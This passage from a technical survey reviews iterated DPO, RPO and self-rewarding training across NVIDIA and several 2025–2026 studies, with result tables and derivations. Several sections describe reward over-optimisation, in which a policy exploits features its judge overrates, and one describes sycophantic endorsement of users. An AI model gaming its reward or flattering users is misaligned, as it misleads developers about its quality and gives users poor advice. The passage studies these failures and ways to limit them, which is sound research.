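IFEval measures how often a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The first round supplied 91% of the total gain on IFEval, 68% on GSM8K and almost all of it on MT-Bench. The third round added half a point on GSM8K and nothing on IFEval. The HumanEval score fell by four problems in the second round and rose by eight, or five points, in the third, so the rise could easily be noise.

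NVIDIA describes a single RPO dataset of 300,000 examples, with responses from several intermediate models, and does not mention generating new responses between rounds. If all three rounds used the same pairs, the later ones did not train on the updated policy's responses. They only reset the reference policy, which in theory has the same effect as using a smaller $\beta$ in a single round. NVIDIA also did not run a control that continued with DPO for as long. Part of the IFEval gain may come from training on similar prompts, because NVIDIA built some of the training prompts from IFEval's instruction templates.

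NVIDIA also ran a slower loop alongside these rounds, first using an open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, to generate training data for an early checkpoint of the 340B model. The resulting chat model outperformed Mixtral and generated better data for a later checkpoint. Each turn started from a newer pretraining checkpoint instead of the previous chat model, so the data improved without drift accumulating in a single policy.

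### Three rounds under one judge

Sun and colleagues extended their controlled tests to three rounds. After each round, the trained policy became the new reference policy, and in the offline runs it also wrote new responses for the judge to score. The table gives win rates in per cent on the test prompts, still against the fine-tuned model, with the change in the judge's average score during each round in parentheses:

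| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline DPO | 68.0 (+0.23) | 76.1 (+0.08) | 83.0 (+0.16) |
| 70B, offline KL matching | 75.9 (+0.28) | 85.2 (+0.12) | 90.3 (+0.11) |
| 70B, online KL matching | 85.7 (+0.45) | 88.3 (+0.07) | 90.1 (+0.07) |

The average score is a better guide than the win rate to whether gains are shrinking, because a win rate flattens as it approaches 100%. The first round brought the largest gain in every row, but the third round's gain was about as large as the second's or larger, so there is no sign of a plateau. Offline training was 10 points behind online training after one round and level with it after three.

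Plain DPO followed the same pattern, so the gains in later rounds don't depend on using margins. They may depend on new prompts. The offline runs used 120,000 prompts in round 1, 100,000 new ones in round 2, and 50,000 new ones plus 50,000 old ones in round 3. No run used all these prompts in one long round. Online training was limited to 250 steps, so the later online rounds may partly have continued unfinished training.

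A bigger limitation is that the same judge supplied both the rewards and the win rates. If it overrates some feature, such as a confident tone, a policy that learns to produce that feature will score better on both measures. The experiment therefore couldn't detect over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues expect little over-optimisation in iterated offline training because developers usually run fewer than ten rounds, which gives the policy few chances to adapt to the scores. But one round with a weak penalty can change the policy more than several rounds with a strong one.

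### Two online rounds in Llama-Nemotron

In NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), two rounds of online RPO raised the Arena-Hard score of the 49-billion-parameter model, Super, from 69.1 to 88.1. Arena-Hard uses a separate judge, not the reward model used in training. Scores also rose on the other benchmarks, which covered maths, coding, science and tool use, except for IFEval, which tests instruction-following. NVIDIA found that training for chat quality and training for exact instruction-following tended to undo each other, so it merged checkpoints as a compromise. It gives no scores for the first round alone, so the result doesn't show what the second round added.

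With NVIDIA's settings of $\beta = 0.00001$ and $\eta = 3$, the two rounds of 500 steps were in effect one run of 1,000. For two responses whose raw scores differ by 1, the reward margin is 3, and matching it would require the difference in log-probabilities to shift by 300,000. Even a shift of 1,000 gives an implicit margin of only 0.01. Training therefore never comes near the target, and the gradient on a given pair stays almost constant. The reward margin still affects training by weighting each update, but the reference policy has almost no influence, so resetting it between rounds changes almost nothing. How far the policy moved depended on the learning rate and on when NVIDIA stopped training.

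### Over-optimisation with a retrained reward model

Developers can retrain the reward model every round on preferences between the policy's new responses, to keep the reward model accurate as the policy drifts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested how well this works in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They trained the policy with PPO, so the results don't directly cover DPO or margin matching, but the loop of sampling, scoring and training is the same.

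The policy had 410 million parameters and the small reward models had 70 or 160 million. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the larger model labelled pairs of new responses to 1,000 instructions, and a small reward model trained on those labels. The policy then trained on the small model's scores for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

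Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round as the small reward models came to agree better with the large one, but some remained after four rounds in every configuration. For most methods, true reward improved little after the third round.

Wolf and colleagues varied three choices that a developer has to make in each round:

- The reward model can train on only the latest preferences, on all preferences so far, or on a sample from every round that keeps the dataset the same size.
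- The policy can train on the latest reward model's score, on the average or the lowest score from all the reward models so far, or on the score of one model made by averaging their parameters.
- The policy can start from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of earlier parameters.

Pooling the preferences from all rounds improved the true reward far more than the other choices. Training the reward model then takes more compute each round, but the training data still includes evidence against earlier exploits, which the latest responses alone may lack. The worst combination was sampling equally from all rounds and starting from the previous policy.

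Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most robust approach, although it discards the previous policy's progress and so limits how far training can go. Policies that carried their parameters forward often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round, even when later reward models were better. This counts against the standard loop of margin matching, in which each round starts from the previous policy. However, the models were very small and the KL penalty was weak, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

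### Peaks and side effects in label-only training

The longest recent round-by-round records come from DPO-style training, where a score decides which response wins but the loss ignores the margin. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained separate models for three goals: shorter proofs, more independent subproofs (modularity), and fewer named lemmas (dependencies). Each round used Pang and colleagues' loss, which adds a supervised term to DPO, and mixed new proofs with those from earlier rounds. The table shows the average improvement per theorem on held-out theorems, taking the best of 16 attempts:

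| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | not run |

Performance on every goal peaked at round two or three and then declined. Lean checks the proofs and a program computes the measures exactly, so an inaccurate reward model can't be the reason. Ahuja and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that the model has learnt the common ways of improving a proof, and later rounds contain few new ones and more noise. Saturation explains a plateau better than a decline, and modularity lost a third of its gain in round four. The share of modularity proofs that Lean accepted stayed at 58%, but the share that were both valid and improved fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the last round made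 the model somewhat worse, perhaps by overfitting it to the narrower examples that were left.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO and found gains that lasted longer but had side effects. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from another model's internal activations. Most of the reward depended on how well a third model could answer questions using only the reconstruction. With a 4-billion-parameter model reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the test score rose from 0.389 before DPO to 0.472 after one round and 0.624 after four. Gains per round shrank after the first few, but the later rounds together added more than the first.

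Meanwhile, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 10.8% and then 36.6%. Average length rose from 29 to 48 words. The reward had no term for repetition, and a model can often still find the answer in repetitive text.

Another test used a different kind of text, one-sentence summaries of clinical notes, and a version of the method in which Llama 3.1 8B read its own activations. After four rounds, reconstructions conveyed the patient's main complaint more often than before DPO (51% against 38%). But accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as answering without any text, and accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%. The score did not capture these losses. Zhao and colleagues stop when validation gains become small and keep the round with the best validation score, which doesn't protect qualities that the score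 leaves out.

Training can also overshoot when the goal is a moderate amount of some behaviour. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to stop siding with users too readily in personal conflicts. The model simulated the other people affected and predicted whether each would find a response acceptable. Responses rated acceptable to everyone became the chosen ones. On general advice questions, the model was meant to endorse the user's actions as often as human advisers do, which was 51–53% of the time in the data used for tuning. Among responses that took a clear stance, its endorsement rate was 83% after one round, 70% after two and 45% after three.

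The last figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the overshoot may not be real. But the rate shows no sign of levelling off, because nothing in the loss stops it at the human rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect over-optimisation and treat the number of rounds as a setting to tune. The rate of statements of intent to cause harm also fell, from 9% to 3%, which was an improvement because the ideal rate is zero.

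The three rounds also caused the model to answer some users as if it were a character in their story, which happened in 27% of responses to the harmful statements. One extra round, trained on pairs in which the preferred response used an assistant's voice, reduced this to 5%. A further round can therefore correct a problem caused by earlier rounds if its data targets that problem.

A growing implicit margin is not evidence that the model is still improving. In one comparison run from the same work, DPO's average implicit margin on the training pairs rose from 1.2 in the first epoch to 10.2 in the third, and the model eventually ranked every pair correctly. Yet when it took a clear stance on new advice questions, it endorsed the user 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the untrained model.

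### When the policy judges itself

Self-rewarding training uses the policy as its own judge, so the developer needs no separate reward model and the judge changes in every round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that uses margins. The reward of a response is its log-probability under the current policy, $r_t(x,y) = \log\pi_t(y \mid x)$, and training fits the difference in this reward between two sampled responses. If margin matching is exact, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\eta = 1$, the closed-form solution gives

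$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\,\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round therefore makes likely responses more likely. This helps if the policy's most probable response is usually good, and does harm otherwise. In the earlier example, three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 started with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, one self-rewarding round changes these to 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, and the average true reward falls from 0.35 to 0.12. After the second round it is 0.02. Each self-rewarding round multiplies the exponent by $1+1/\beta$, whereas a fixed reward model only adds the same amount each time, so self-rewarding makes the policy lose variety much faster.

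In the more common version, the policy grades its own responses and trains on the resulting labels with DPO. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives one reason this can stall. DPO's gradient is a weight multiplied by the difference between two directions, one that makes the chosen response more likely and one that makes the rejected response more likely. Over successive rounds, the model's internal representations of the two responses become more alike, so the difference shrinks towards zero. Resetting the reference policy restores the weight but not the difference. The paper proposes taking rejected responses from an earlier model and chosen ones from a later model, and keeping a pair only if the chosen response scores higher.

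Training a model to prefer later models' responses to earlier ones' can amplify its existing traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied rounds in which the chosen responses always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, with no reward model or quality filter. They first gave the model a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. When each round continued from the previous policy, the trait usually grew, and in some runs it became extreme. Sentences also became much shorter and more repetitive by the fourth round, although the judge's coherence scores fell only moderately. When each round restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly stayed the same or faded.

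The mathematics of DPO explains the growth but not why restarting prevents it. With chosen responses from $\pi_t$, rejected ones from $\pi_0$ and unlimited data, the implicit reward at DPO's optimum is $\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, up to a constant. If the round continues from $\pi_t$ and uses it as the reference policy, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_0} = \Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0} + \text{constant}.$$

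At $\beta = 0.1$, a round multiplies the departure from the initial model by 11, or by 10 if training restarts from $\pi_0$, so in theory the trait should grow in both cases. With restarts, however, Roe and colleagues saw it grow only when they combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and even then the growth stopped after the second round. A likely explanation, which also fits this one case of growth, is that the runs were too short to reach the optimum. A policy that restarts then loses the distance it has covered, while one that continues accumulates it.

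Supervised training on the model's own outputs rarely strengthened a trait, doing so in only 12 of 270 runs in one set on free-form documents. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that supervised training on the chosen reconstructions barely raised quality scores, whereas DPO on the same pairs clearly raised them. The comparison between chosen and rejected responses seems to drive both the improvement and the drift.

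### Why gains stop, and which remedies help

These results point to four causes of stalling or decline, and each responds to different remedies:

| Cause | Fresh reward model | New prompts | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar samples with small margins | helps if it makes finer distinctions | help if the policy's responses still vary in quality | only saves compute |
| Policy exploits the judge | helps, with labels on current responses | rarely help | helps, if a separate judge decides |
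| Responses grow longer | helps only if its labels don't favour length | rarely help | limits the growth |
| Responses lose variety | little help | limited help | limits the loss |

Small margins partly reflect a policy that has already improved. In the three-response example with a fixed reward model, two samples from the policy are the same response 36% of the time after one round and 65% after three. The model learns nothing from these identical pairs under margin matching. Near ties between different responses should also do less harm under margin matching than under DPO, which pushes them apart again after every reset. However, none of the studies here tested this by running both losses over many rounds.

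It is harder to notice when the policy exploits the reward model, because the training score keeps rising. New prompts don't correct the reward model, which will probably overrate the same features on them. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, new labels on the policy's current responses reduced the problem. Without new labels, a developer can stop training early, but needs a measure that the policy did not train on to decide when.

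Responses can grow longer because the judge is biased towards length or because longer answers are better. A retrained reward model will have the same bias if the people or models that label the new pairs also favour length. A length-controlled win rate can rise while responses grow much longer, as in the DNO results, so developers still need to monitor length during training.

Losing variety in responses limits later rounds because the policy can learn only from responses it still produces. Keeping the original model in the reference policy, or restarting from it, addresses this more directly than new labels do. Reusing old responses can also help, but Ahuja and colleagues' models got worse even though each round reused earlier proofs.

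### Rounds in recent open recipes

In the 2025 Llama-Nemotron family, NVIDIA used a different method for each model size. Super had two rounds of online RPO. The 8-billion-parameter Nano had two rounds of offline RPO. The first taught it to switch its step-by-step reasoning on and off, and the second used new responses from the policy to improve instruction-following. Together, the two rounds raised Nano's IFEval score from 69.9% to 79.3% with reasoning on. For the largest model, the 253-billion-parameter Ultra, NVIDIA used 30 steps of GRPO instead of RPO.

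Sun and colleagues recommend iterated online training when a strong reward model or a program that checks answers is available. When a developer can pay for human labels, they recommend offline rounds with a new preference dataset each time, as Meta did for Llama 3. Both approaches train with KL matching.

The specialised models from 2026 were mostly trained in rounds that did not use reward margins. Ahuja and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both had numerical scores for every response but used them only to form pairs for DPO-style losses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had only accept-or-reject judgments, which contain little margin information. They collected pairs over three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, and training on those pairs also made a 32-billion-parameter model less sycophantic, although the larger model had written none of the responses. For some goals, a developer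 can therefore reuse the data from earlier rounds instead of repeating the loop for each model.
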